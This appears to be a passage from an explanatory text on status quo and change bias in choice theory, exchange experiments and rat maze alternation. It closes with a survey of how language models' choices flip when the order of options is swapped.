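The chooser's final choice can depend on which option it starts with. Apesteguia and Ballester give the example of someone who prefers *x* when *x* is the status quo, prefers *y* when *y* is, and is indifferent when neither is, so whoever sets the starting option determines the outcome. They see this example as an abstract version of Knetsch's exchange experiment, in which most people kept whichever of two gifts they had received.

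They also prove that, for at least one pair of options, a chooser that satisfies the axioms and has some status quo bias must stay with whichever option came first. This is because requiring the final choice to be the same from every starting point reduces all the separate rankings to one, which removes the bias.

### A cycle among three options

*Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) offers a psychological account of status quo bias. In this theory, people judge a bundle of goods by the gains and losses it would bring relative to a reference point. Losses count for more than equal gains (loss aversion), and a second unit gained or lost matters less than the first (diminishing sensitivity). *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001; journal version 2003) shows that this theory prevents cycles of two bundles but allows cycles of three.

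The example uses a simple version of the theory, in which the value of an exchange is the sum of the values of the changes in each good. Under loss aversion, the value of gaining some amount of a good plus the value of losing the same amount is negative. An exchange and its reverse pair each gain with an equal loss, so their values also add up to a negative number. At least one of the two exchanges must therefore be unattractive, which rules out a two-step cycle.

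For three bundles, Munro and Sugden choose these values:

| Change in quantity | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good | −14 | −13 | 12 | 13 |
| Second good | −18 | −10 | 9 | 17 |

The bundles are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), where the first number is the quantity of the first good. Someone who exchanges (1, 3) for (2, 2) gains one unit of the first good, worth 12, and loses one unit of the second, worth −10. The exchange has a value of 2. The same calculation gives every other exchange:

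| Bundle held | Exchange for (1, 3) | Exchange for (2, 2) | Exchange for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | – | 2 | −5 |
| (2, 2) | −4 | – | 2 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | −4 | – |

A person who starts with (1, 3) moves to (2, 2), then to (3, 1), then back to (1, 3), and considers every exchange an improvement. The three reverse exchanges all look like losses, so the person shows status quo bias or a stable preference in each pair. Removing any one bundle stops the cycling. With only (1, 3) and (2, 2) available, for instance, the person settles on (2, 2).

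The first good makes the cycle possible. Gaining two units of it one at a time adds 12 + 12 = 24 in value, but losing both at once subtracts only 14, because the second lost unit adds just 1 to the loss. If the second unit added more than 4, the person would refuse the last exchange and stay with (3, 1). Diminishing sensitivity to losses therefore has to be quite steep to produce a cycle with these numbers.

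Munro and Sugden note that cycles of any length are impossible if the value functions are strictly concave, meaning that each further unit gained adds less value and each further unit lost takes away more. Over a complete cycle, the changes in each good add up to zero, so the average change is zero and has zero value. With a strictly concave function, the average value of several different changes is lower than the value of their average. The total value around the cycle is therefore negative, so the person will see at least one exchange as a loss and refuse it.

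If people's choices cycled in this way, goods would circulate endlessly in markets unless trading costs stopped them. In the example, a cost equivalent to more than 2 per exchange would be enough. Munro and Sugden do not find it credible that cycles are a normal feature of behaviour, although they allow for slow ones such as changes in fashion. They knew of no evidence of cycles of this kind, and they add that all the experimental findings they review can be explained without diminishing sensitivity to losses.

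But the lack of evidence is a weak argument here. In the experiment they call the classic one, each person could exchange only once, and this cycle needs three exchanges, so the experiment could not have revealed it.

### Holdings that nobody wants to trade away

Munro and Sugden exclude cycles from their theory with an axiom called weak acyclicity. It requires that if a person moves from *x* to *y* through a series of exchanges, each of which they are willing to make at the time, they do not strictly prefer *x* once they have *y*. Apesteguia and Ballester note that this axiom is equivalent to their own condition on paths.

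Munro and Sugden justify the axiom partly by analogy with standard consumer theory, which needs a similar assumption to guarantee that a utility function exists. They also argue that whatever causes reference effects makes people reluctant to leave the status quo, and that every step of a cycle requires leaving it. They describe a two-step cycle as the exact opposite of status quo bias. This psychological argument is convincing for two options but weaker for three, since the person in their own example is averse to losses and still cycles.

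Their theory replaces the usual best choice with a "reflexive optimum", a bundle that its owner would not exchange for any other available bundle. To prove that one exists, they consider the function that maps each bundle to the available bundle its owner would most prefer. This function is continuous if goods are divisible and preferences are continuous and strictly convex (roughly, a mixture is better than the extremes). Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the function maps at least one bundle to itself, and that bundle is a reflexive optimum.

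The proof does not apply to a choice between two separate libraries, because no option lies between them. Under the switch rule, neither library is a reflexive optimum.

Even when a reflexive optimum exists, a series of exchanges may not reach it. Munro and Sugden prove that with weak acyclicity, a person's holdings get closer and closer to the set of reflexive optima if the person keeps making worthwhile exchanges and doesn't settle for ever smaller gains while larger ones are available. The holdings may still circulate near this set without settling on one bundle. Munro and Sugden need a stronger axiom to rule this out, under which no series of acceptable exchanges takes the person some distance away and then back to almost the same bundle.

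### Deriving the absence of cycles

*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) later derives acyclicity from weaker assumptions about status quo bias. The first is that someone who leaves *x* for *y* would also accept *y* over *x* in a choice with no status quo. The second is that anyone who accepts *y* over *x* with no status quo would keep *y* after getting it. The third, status quo irrelevance, is that a bad enough current option has no effect on the choice among the others.

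They prove that, under the usual consistency conditions, such a person acts as if guided by a single utility function *U* that doesn't depend on the status quo. The status quo only removes some options from consideration, and the person picks the remaining option with the highest utility. A cycle from *x* to *y* to *z* and back to *x* would require *U*(*y*) > *U*(*x*), *U*(*z*) ≥ *U*(*y*) and *U*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*z*), which is impossible.

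Unlike the chooser in the 2005 paper, this one can switch more than once. Suppose *z*, *x* and *y* have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and someone who has *z* does not consider *y*. This person moves to *x*, then considers *y*, moves to it and stops. The model therefore allows gradual improvement but not cycles. But its assumptions do not describe everyone. Masatlioglu and Ok report an experiment by Masatlioglu and Uler in which between 75% and 85% of subjects, depending on the treatment, satisfied status quo irrelevance.

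*Costly switching from a status quo* instead models the bias as a cost of switching that depends on both the old option and the new one. The agent chooses the option with the highest utility after subtracting this cost. If every switch has a positive cost, the agent moves only to options with higher utility, so cycles of any length are again impossible.

In both models, every option has a utility that does not depend on what the chooser currently has, and no switch lowers it. The person in the three-bundle example has no such utility, because the value of each bundle depends on the one it would replace. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) studies consumers whose tastes adapt to what they consume. He proves that if people tend to resist change and then get used to it, a series of steps that each look like an improvement never leads back to its start. Conversely,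 he proves that if no such series is circular, a single function shows which bundles a person can reach from which others by these steps.

Von Weizsäcker's theorem also requires continuity and regularity conditions, so it does not automatically apply to a short list of separate options. His evidence that people have such preferences is much less rigorous than his mathematics. He offers the success of western society over several centuries as "proof" (the quotation marks are his), but economic growth has many other possible causes.

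All of these derivations assume that an option does not become less attractive when it is the status quo. An agent with a strong bias toward change violates that assumption, so none of the theorems rules out cycling by such an agent.

### Foresight and slower adjustment

Munro and Sugden, like Apesteguia and Ballester, assume that the reference point changes as soon as the chooser switches. Munro and Sugden cite evidence that a few minutes of ownership can be enough to change it. They also distinguish between what people own and what they are used to consuming. Someone who buys a newspaper every morning does not own one while walking to the news-stand, but may still think of buying it as the status quo.

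Slower adjustment can lengthen a cycle without ending it. If the person in the three-bundle example gets used to a new bundle only after ten choices, a complete cycle takes thirty choices instead of three. The cycling stops only if the reference point never changes. For example, someone who always judges from (1, 3) picks (2, 2) every time.

The assumption of myopia also has some support. Munro and Sugden cite Loewenstein and Adler, who found some evidence that people fail to predict how their preferences will change when their possessions do. But myopia alone does not cause cycling. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, give the example of a person who gets 1 unit of utility from drinking alcohol and loses 2 from being drunk. A myopic person treats being drunk or sober as fixed, so alcohol looks better by 1 in either state. This person makes the same mistake every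 time, drinking and ending up with −1, whereas someone with foresight abstains and gets 0.

Dalton and Ghosal prove that, under certain technical conditions, myopic choices settle if the feedback is increasing, meaning that choosing more of something puts the person in a state that favours choosing at least as much again. A cycle between two options needs the opposite feedback, in which having one option makes the other more attractive.

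In *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, Day (1986) uses results from earlier work with Benhabib to describe a consumer with this kind of feedback. Buying more of a certain good makes the consumer want more of it next time, until spending on it reaches half of their income. Beyond that point, buying more makes them want less of it next time. If *s* is the share of income that the consumer spends on the good, the next share is *rs*(1 − *s*), where *r* increases with income.

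For low values of *r*, spending settles at a steady level. With *r* = 3.2, it eventually alternates between about 51% and 80% of income, even though prices and income stay the same. A reflexive optimum exists at about 69%, because that share would reproduce itself exactly, but the consumer settles there only if they start from it or happen to land on it. When *r* is above about 3.57, spending can become erratic.

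Day also argues that people who foresee changes in their tastes may still cycle. For example, suppose that for the library agent, A is better than B by 0.3 and the proposed option gets a bonus of 0.2, which is a real benefit from novelty. A myopic agent stays with A because 0.3 is more than 0.2. But alternating gives 0.2 on B and 0.5 on A, an average of 0.35 per step, so an agent with foresight would alternate if moving were free. If the bonus were only an error of judgement, alternating would average 0.15, and the agent with foresight would stay with A. Foresight therefore prevents cycling that results from a mistake, but can cause it when the agent really benefits from change.

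Munro and Sugden consider cycles implausible as a general feature of behaviour, whereas Day rejects acyclic preferences "out of hand" because people so often seek novelty or variety. A person who alternates between fish and meat may simply be tired of the previous day's meal, so everyday variety does not settle the disagreement.

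## Experiments with people and animals: keeping or leaving the last choice

People who have just received an object usually decline to swap it, while rats that have just visited one arm of a maze usually enter the other arm next. If repeated often enough, these habits would keep the people on one option and make the rats alternate.

### Mugs and chocolate

Knetsch (1989) describes the best-known exchange experiment in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*. He gave 76 students a coffee mug each, had them fill in a short questionnaire, then offered them a large Swiss chocolate bar in exchange. To swap, they only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. Another 87 students started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug, and 55 started with nothing and chose between the two.

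| Group | Ended with the mug | Ended with the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Given a mug (76 students) | 89% | 11% |
| Given chocolate (87 students) | 10% | 90% |
| Given neither (55 students) | 56% | 44% |

Based on the choices of students who started with nothing, about 44% of those with mugs would be expected to swap for chocolate, but only 11% did. Of those with chocolate, 10% swapped for a mug, compared with an expected 56%.

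This is a label-swap test on groups. The mug's share is 89% when it is the current option and 10% when it is the proposed one, so the label effect is 0.10 − 0.89 = −0.79. If every student chose with these probabilities over a long series of offers, they would switch at about one offer in ten. But we can't infer any one person's probabilities from a group's percentages. The 11% who gave up their mugs may have strongly preferred chocolate and would then never have swapped back.

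Each student received only one offer, so nobody could reverse a choice. A second offer would have tested Munro and Sugden's suggestion that a student who took the chocolate would almost immediately have come to prefer it to the mug.

Knetsch also measured the effect in money. He gave 41 students two smaller chocolate bars and asked for the lowest sum they would accept for both. Another 39 received two dollars and named the smallest number of bars they would accept instead. A random draw then set the terms of the exchange, so students did best by stating their true minimum. Knetsch used a practice question to check that they understood this, and ended the experiment in any group where more than a quarter got it wrong.

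Students who started with chocolate valued a bar at $1.83 on average, compared with $0.90 for those who started with money. At any price in between, the average student would follow the keep rule and stay with whichever they had. In the threshold model, these figures correspond to a bar worth about $1.37 and a penalty of about 47 cents on whatever is proposed.

### Imaginary decisions and their replication

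The effect was much weaker among the 486 students in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, who received no payment and owned none of the things they chose between. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarize it with two equations. If a share *N* of people pick an option when nothing is the status quo, then 0.17 + 0.83*N* pick it when it is the status quo and 0.83*N* pick it when something else is. Two equally popular options would therefore split about 59% to 41% in favour of the status quo.

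The difference between the two equations is 0.17 for every value of *N*, so the label effect is −0.17, compared with −0.79 for Knetsch's mugs. Someone who left either of two equally popular options with a probability of 0.41 would switch often, but less often than someone who chose by tossing a coin.

Some of the 0.17 could be position bias, because the status quo option always came first on the page. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) removed this problem by randomizing the order. After publicly registering their plans, they put four of the original questions to Americans recruited online, 311 in one experiment and 316 in another a year later. Participants had to identify the status quo correctly before they saw the options.

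The bias appeared in the questions about a safety budget, an investment and a teaching job, which makes position an unlikely explanation for the original result. It did not appear consistently in the question about the colour of a new car, although the 1988 study had found it there for all four colours. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour takes only a word to the dealer, whereas a new job may make people think of the expense of moving and the risk of disliking the workplace. If they are right, part of the apparent bias is a sensible allowance for expenses and risks that the question did not mention.

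Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, used a chatbot to ask 1,100 people two-option versions of the three questions that had already produced the effect, as a baseline for tests of language models. They again found robust biases. The result shows that the effect also occurs when a chatbot asks the questions, but because they reused questions known to produce it, the result doesn't show how many kinds of decision it affects.

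### Decisions that people make more than once

In the second part of their questionnaire, Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to lease aircraft for a regional airline in each of two years. Changing the fleet between years cost nothing. One group received a good economic forecast for the first year and a bad one for the second, and another received the forecasts in the opposite order. When the choice was between a small and a large fleet, 79% of the first group and 86% of the second kept the same fleet in both years.

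Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that those percentages do not establish a bias, because some students may have considered the same fleet best under either forecast. They instead compared students who faced the same forecast with and without an earlier choice. In the version they consider cleanest, 87% chose a large fleet when the good forecast came first, but only 66% when it followed a bad year. With a bad forecast, 62% chose a large fleet in the first year and 79% after a good year. Later choices therefore shifted towards earlier ones. The differences were too small to be statistically reliable in the two-fleet version, and another version produced small differences in the opposite direction.

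Employees' health insurance choices were recorded over a longer period. An earlier study by Neipp and Zeckhauser found that only about 3% of Harvard employees changed plan each year. To test whether this was bias or a stable preference, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared long-standing members with new employees of the same age, who had no current plan to keep. Among people aged 42 to 51, 43% of the long-standing members had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of the new employees.

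Some of this difference may be reasonable, since a patient who has used the same doctor for years loses something by moving to a plan that restricts the choice of doctor. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan without that restriction, 466 members moved to it within a year, about 5% of everyone enrolled. People were evidently willing to switch when the new plan resembled the old one.

American university staff could change each year, at no cost, how their pension contributions were divided between a bond fund and a share fund. In a survey by the pension provider, 72% had never made a change, 20% had made one and 8% had made more than one. The average member had belonged for twelve years. Returning to an earlier division takes at least two changes, so at most 8% of members could have done so.

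### Trading experience and changed procedures

Economists have challenged the exchange experiments, arguing that the effect may disappear among practised traders. In a field experiment that John List published in 2003, visitors to a sports card show received one of two collectibles of similar value and could swap it for the other. Professional dealers swapped almost half the time, about as often as one would expect if the item they received first didn't affect their choice. Inexperienced collectors swapped much less often.

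Dealers may have been different to begin with, since people who dislike parting with things are unlikely to become dealers. List therefore gave people market experience as part of the experiment in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2011). He found that experience alone can remove the gap between what people will pay for a good and what they will accept to give it up. But a little practice is not always enough, since Knetsch cites his own work with Thaler and Kahneman, in which the gap persisted through repeated market rounds with binding trades.

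Reluctance to swap also depends on the experimental procedure. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler repeated the exchange experiment in 2007 after removing features that might have suggested that the first item was better or that the experimenter wanted people to keep it. The reluctance disappeared, then returned when they restored the usual procedure. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden disputed the accuracy of the results reported in Plott and Zeiler's related work on buying and selling prices. In *The Willingness to Pay--Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2011) reply that all their data on mugs contradict the theory that ownership itself raises an item's value. They accept that gaps between buying and selling prices remain for lottery tickets, but connect these with unstable attitudes towards uncertainty.

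Another possible cause is that people become attached to whatever they expect to own. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested this with a mug and a pen, varying only the probability that a participant would end up owning each. Expectations alone produced none of the effect. Together with Plott and Zeiler's result, this suggests that much of Knetsch's 89% and 90% comes from how the experimenter hands over the first item, so these figures are a poor guide to how strongly people generally prefer to keep what they have.

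However, the critics' results do not suggest that people would keep alternating if they chose repeatedly. If List's dealers swapped half the time because half of them had received the item they liked less, each would swap once and then stop. People without a status quo bias would simply choose on merit. None of these experiments found people who wanted whichever item they did not have, so the axioms that Apesteguia and Ballester and other theorists based on such findings remain reasonable for this kind of exchange.

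### Rats that go to the other arm

Rats in a T-shaped maze tend not to repeat their last choice. The maze is a corridor that ends in one arm to the left and one to the right. The experimenter places a rat at the foot of the corridor, lets it enter an arm, then brings it back to choose again. Neither arm needs to contain food. A rat choosing at random would switch arms half the time, but healthy rats tested after a short interval typically switch about 70% to 85% of the time. Psychologists call this spontaneous alternation.

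Many tests end after two choices, too few to show a sustained pattern. In 1998, Robert Gerlai introduced a longer version for mice, with one forced visit followed by fourteen free choices. Healthy mice alternated more often than chance predicts, but this is a tendency rather than a strict A, B, A, B pattern. An animal with an 80% chance of alternating each time would make all fourteen choices without a repeat only about once in 23 attempts.

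One early explanation was that the rat avoids repeating a movement, as if briefly tired of it. In an ordinary T-maze, a different turn always leads to a different arm, so the experimenter cannot tell whether the rat is avoiding the turn or the place. Kay Montgomery separated the two possibilities in *A Test of Two Explanations of Spontaneous Alternation* (1952) by using a cross-shaped maze that the rat could enter from the south or the north.

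Suppose a rat starts from the south and turns left into the west arm. It then starts from the north, where a left turn leads east. If it is avoiding the turn it just made, it will turn right and enter the west arm again. If it is avoiding the arm it just visited, it will turn left again and enter the east arm. Montgomery's rats alternated between places, even when this meant repeating a turn.

A rat needs some way of telling which arm it visited last. In *Cues for Spontaneous Alternation* (1966), Robert Douglas moved rats between mazes to find out what they used, and identified their sense of direction and the scent trail from the previous visit. The scent trail is an observable record of the last choice, because it changes what the rat encounters at the junction. The sense of direction works only if the rat remembers which way it went, and an observer cannot see that memory.

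### Dember's experiment with a changed arm

The rat might be avoiding what it has already seen, or it might be attracted to what has changed. These explanations are hard to separate in an ordinary maze because the arm the rat did not visit is both less familiar and a change from the last one. William Dember found a way to tell them apart in *Response by the Rat to Environmental Change* (1956).

Dember's maze had one black arm and one white arm. At first, glass barriers at the junction let each rat see both arms but not enter them. He then took the rat out and changed one arm so that both were black or both were white. When he put the rat back and opened the arms, most rats entered the arm that had changed.

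Both arms were now the same colour, so a rat that was merely tired of black or white had no reason to prefer either one. It had not entered an arm before, so it was not avoiding a recent turn or visit. To pick out the changed arm, it had to compare what it saw with what it remembered.

Dember's rats differ a little from the library agent with change bias, because they had no current option to leave. They favoured an arm whose appearance had changed, whereas the agent favours an option labelled as a change. But an attraction to change can also explain why a rat alternates in an ordinary maze, if the rat notices that the other arm differs from the one it has just visited.

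### Delay and damage to the hippocampus

If alternation depends on the last choice, it should disappear when the animal can no longer use a record of that choice. As the interval between visits lengthens, the alternation rate does fall towards 50%, over minutes or hours depending on the strain of rat and how long it spent in the first arm.

Damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for remembering places, has a similar effect even when the interval is short. In *Alternation and Exploration in Rats with Hippocampal Lesions* (1962), Roberts, Dember and Brodwick found that rats with such damage no longer alternated reliably. In *T-Maze Alternation in the Rodent* (2006), Robert Deacon and Nicholas Rawlins describe the test as very sensitive to hippocampal damage but add that other brain structures also contribute. A low score therefore does not by itself show that memory has failed, because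 the animal may remember its last visit but have lost interest in exploring.

Both results fit the two-state model, in which a chooser that ignores its last choice switches at most half the time.

### Rats that prefer one side

In *Neurochemical Correlate of a Spatial Preference in Rats* (1974), Zimmerberg, Glick and Jerussi reported that individual rats favoured the left or the right arm of a T-maze. The striatum, a brain region involved in movement, contained more dopamine on the side opposite the preferred arm. A rat with a complete side preference enters the same arm every time, like the library agent when it always picks the first item in a fixed list.

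A count of left and right visits across a group can hide the difference. If half the rats always go left and half always go right, the group enters each arm equally often, just as a group of alternating rats does. The experimenter has to follow each rat from one choice to the next. These invented figures show what would appear:

| Rat | Goes left after a left visit | Goes left after a right visit | Share of visits to the left | Alternation rate |
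|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tends to alternate | 20% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Prefers the left | 90% | 90% | 90% | 18% |
| Prefers the left and tends to alternate | 60% | 95% | 70% | 56% |

The last rat's alternation rate looks close to chance, but a rat that went left 70% of the time regardless of its last visit would alternate only 42% of the time.

An experimenter can also distinguish alternating from settling by blocking one arm of the maze on the first visit. After a forced visit to one arm, a rat that alternates goes to the other. A rat with a strong preference for the left goes left whichever arm it was forced to visit. Because the maze is the same for both animals, this is the clearest experimental way to tell the two tendencies apart. Outside the laboratory, a series of choices rarely includes a forced one.

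### When alternation is useful

Deacon and Rawlins interpret spontaneous alternation as exploration, which helps an animal find food, water, mates or shelter, so it is not evidence of a mistake. A rat that has just inspected one arm learns more from visiting the other, and after enough time the first arm may be worth checking again. Because that return visit has a purpose, it does not meet the definition of cycling.

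Leaving can make sense even after a successful visit, because an animal that has just eaten the food in one place will find none there if it returns immediately. In *Food-Searching Strategies in Young Rats* (1978), David Olton and Philip Schlosberg found that young rats learned more easily to look for food in a new place than to go back to where they had just found some. The library agent has no such reason to leave, because using a library does not deplete it.

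An experimenter who wanted to show that a rat was alternating by mistake would have to put food in the same arm every time, give the rat a chance to learn this, and find that it still kept visiting the empty arm. Rats can learn to enter the same arm repeatedly when only that arm contains food. In the threshold model, they do this once the food arm's advantage *d* exceeds the bonus *b* for the arm not visited last.

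## Order-swap tests of language models

A language model keeps nothing from one separate call to the next, so a tester can ask a question, swap the two options and ask again. Testing whether a rat prefers one side of a maze is harder, because the experimenter has to block an arm and then wait for the rat's next visit.

### How to read the result

Suppose the library agent answers an order-swap test by number, and library A is option 1 in the first prompt and option 2 in the second. If the agent answers "1" and then "2", it has picked library A both times. If it answers "1" both times, it has picked a different library each time, which researchers call a flip. A preference for the first option listed is a primacy bias, and a preference for the last is a recency bias.

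A single flip may be chance, since an agent that tossed a coin would flip in half of all tests. Over many tests, the direction of the flips helps to distinguish bias from chance, because a coin would favour both slots equally. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which had models compare summaries, order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and was much less lopsided, choosing the second slot in 68 and the first in 38.

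### Résumés and paint colours

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) on two tasks. In one, the model had to pick the stronger of two résumés for a job as an engineer, nurse, journalist or estate agent. In the other, it had to pick the better of two paint colours for a child's room. Both tasks had four tiers of quality, and the two options in a pair always came from the same tier.

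The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The point at which the preference changed depended on the model and the task:

| Model | Colour tiers where the first option did better | Résumé tiers where the first option did better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Top two | Top one |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Top one | Top one |
| Llama 3 8B | Top three | Top two |

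In the remaining tiers, the second option did better. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard learned in training, but they have no direct evidence for this. If the library agent behaved the same way and always saw the list in the same order, it would favour A when both libraries were good and B when both were poor. It could then switch once from A to B as both libraries aged, even if A stayed better throughout.

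The slot usually outweighed the candidate's gender as well. GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate in its favoured slot 93.6% of the time when both candidates had the same gender, and 92.8% of the time when one was a man and the other a woman.

### Robust, fragile and indifferent preferences

An agent that always picks the first slot may have no preference between the options, in which case the slot merely breaks a tie. It may also have a real preference that the slot overrides. To separate these cases, Yin and colleagues asked the same questions at temperature 0, where answers hardly vary, and at temperature 1, where they vary more. They divide preferences into three kinds:

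| Preference | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1, over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option in both orders | Picks that option more than half the time |
| Fragile | Same slot in both orders | Picks one option more than half the time |
| Indifferent | Same slot in both orders | Picks each option half the time |

Their numerical example shows how randomness can reveal a fragile preference. Option *a* is worth 5, option *b* is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without randomness, the first option always wins. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's score, *a* wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Over both orders, *b* therefore wins 62.5% of the choices.

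Three models and four tiers gave twelve colour comparisons. At temperature 0, the models picked the same slot at least 98% of the time in all twelve, which looks like complete indifference to colour. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. In those eight, the model at temperature 0 picked the colour it preferred less in about half of its answers, whenever that colour was in the favoured slot. One of the résumés was 1.5 times as likely to win as its rival at temperature 1.

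"Worse" here means worse by the model's own choices at temperature 1, since nobody can say which colour is correct. Yin and colleagues also selected pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so their results show what happens in close decisions but can't be used to estimate how common such decisions are.

### Nearly identical stories

Lech Mazur's LLM Position Bias Benchmark, launched in April 2026 (@LechMazur, 2026), tests an even closer choice. *Ingest*, a review of the published data, gives more detail. For each of 193 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each made the same small change to a short story, producing two nearly identical versions. Each of 27 judge models saw every pair in both orders, rated the versions, and named a winner or declared a tie.

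On average, the judges picked the version shown first 63.3% of the time. The median judge changed its choice when the order was swapped in 44.8% of the pairs for which it named a winner both times. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, had the highest flip rate, at 66.3%. Xiaomi's MiMo flipped in 19.8%, but it named a winner in both orders for only 54.9% of the pairs, so its low rate partly reflects its many ties. Mistral Large 3 mostly favoured the version shown second.

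These rates are probably much higher than they would be for options that differ in substance, and there are no human rates to compare them with. The benchmark also asked each judge only once in each order, so a flip rate of 45% does not by itself prove a position bias, because a judge choosing at random would flip about as often. The preference for the first version is better evidence, as is GPT-5.4's flip rate of 66.3%, which is well above chance.

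### The effect of uncertainty

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino varied how hard it was to choose between two answers to the same questions. Five models chose between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one for 7,609 questions in Italian. At first the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Labruna and colleagues then removed the passage, and finally replaced both answers with irrelevant ones, arbitrarily treating one as correct. In a separate test, the models compared two replies from an online debate, one of which had changed the original poster's mind.

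The table gives each model's accuracy with the correct answer first minus its accuracy with the correct answer second, in percentage points. A positive number means the model did better when the correct answer came first.

| Model | Passage included | Passage removed | Both answers irrelevant | Debate replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 37 | 54 | −35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 3 | −18 | −52 |
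| Gemini 1.5 | 2 | 15 | 35 | −49 |
| Gemini 2 | 2 | −7 | −27 | −30 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 | −12 | 42 | −64 |

For every model, the gap grew as the model was given less evidence, but the favoured slot was unpredictable. Phi-4 favoured the second slot without the passage and the first slot when both answers were irrelevant. Labruna and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but three levels of difficulty are too few to establish a curve. The figures for irrelevant answers are less reliable because some models gave no usable answer to as many as a quarter of those questions.

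All five models favoured the second of the two debate replies. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often follows a weaker one.

Other work also links the bias to close decisions. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) had 15 models compare answers to questions and found that verdicts became more consistent as the difference in quality between the answers grew. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) examined 41 openly available models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model's flips were concentrated on questions where its two leading options had similar probabilities. The paper does not claim to have shown that uncertainty causes the flips, but the threshold model predicts this pattern for a fixed bonus.

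The same model can therefore look reliable in one test and unreliable in another. In *Do the Options Read the Model, or Does Their Position?* (2026), Gemma 4 31B sorted items such as customer messages and hardware into categories. Its answer changed with the order of the options for at most 2.4% of the items in any set. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked a compressed version of the model which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Its answer changed with the order in 19.8% of the pairs where it made a choice.

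GPT-5.6-Terra had a similar rate of 18.8%, while Qwen3.8-27B flipped in 43.8% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 46.2%. Yazan turned reasoning off for all four models and asked each question once in each order, so some of these flips may be due to chance. However, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 on a scale from 0 (the slot makes no difference) to 1 (the model always picks the same slot), and random answers would have scored near 0.

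Other recent tests fall between these extremes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models judged chatbot responses containing advertisements and gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average when the order of the responses was swapped. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), ten of the eleven models judging research ideas gave consistent verdicts on 70.6% to 92.5% of pairs, and the eleventh, GPT-4o, did so on 45.0%.

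Li and colleagues report that "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, show almost no position bias on multiple-choice questions. Those questions have a correct answer that reasoning can find, whereas two nearly identical stories may offer nothing to find. This could explain why GPT-5.4's result on the nearly identical stories seems to conflict with theirs. They also measure changes in overall accuracy, which can miss flips. If changing the order makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, accuracy stays the same.

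### From flips to switches

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly for a hundred projects, each with its own pair of libraries. Swapping the order of the libraries changes the agent's choice for 45 of the pairs, and nothing else changes it. If every prompt lists a project's libraries in the same order, no project ever switches, although some may be using the worse library.

If the software shuffles the order at every call, the 55 projects with stable choices still never switch. Each of the other 45 gets the same order as last time on about half of its steps, and switches on the other half. Across all hundred projects, about 22% of successive decisions therefore differ, and almost all of these are reversals.

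Neither arrangement produces steady alternation, which would need a list that changes with the agent's last choice or on a schedule. Under shuffling, a project whose agent flips would have only a 1 in 512 chance of alternating strictly through ten choices. If the benchmark's 63% and 45% came from a single judge, that judge would pick the second option in both orders for about 9% of pairs. Projects choosing between such pairs would alternate if the current library always came first.

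The calculation assumes that answers are stable when the order stays the same. If random variation caused all the flips, the projects would switch on about 45% of steps whether the order was fixed or shuffled. With a fixed order, the switch rate is the share of answers that change when the tester repeats the same prompt. With shuffling, it is the average of that share and the flip rate, because the order changes on half of the steps.

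### Repeating the question in the same order

Many order-swap studies never repeat an identical prompt, so they provide only half of what this calculation needs. Yin and colleagues, however, asked each colour question 50 times in each order, and at temperature 0 the models almost always chose their favoured slot. If the list had stayed in one order, those models would almost never have switched options.

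Shi and colleagues measured both kinds of change for a wider range of models. At temperature 1, they asked each question three times with the options in the same order and scored each model by the share of its answers that matched the most common one. With two possible answers, either all three agree or one differs from the other two, so the chance that two answers to the same prompt differ is twice the score's shortfall from 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, for example, so two of its answers to the same prompt differ 8% of the time.

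The table applies this conversion to their results on MT-Bench, a set of general questions. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Model | Answers differ, same order | Answers differ, order exchanged | Predicted switch rate with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 1% | 24% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 20% | 14% |
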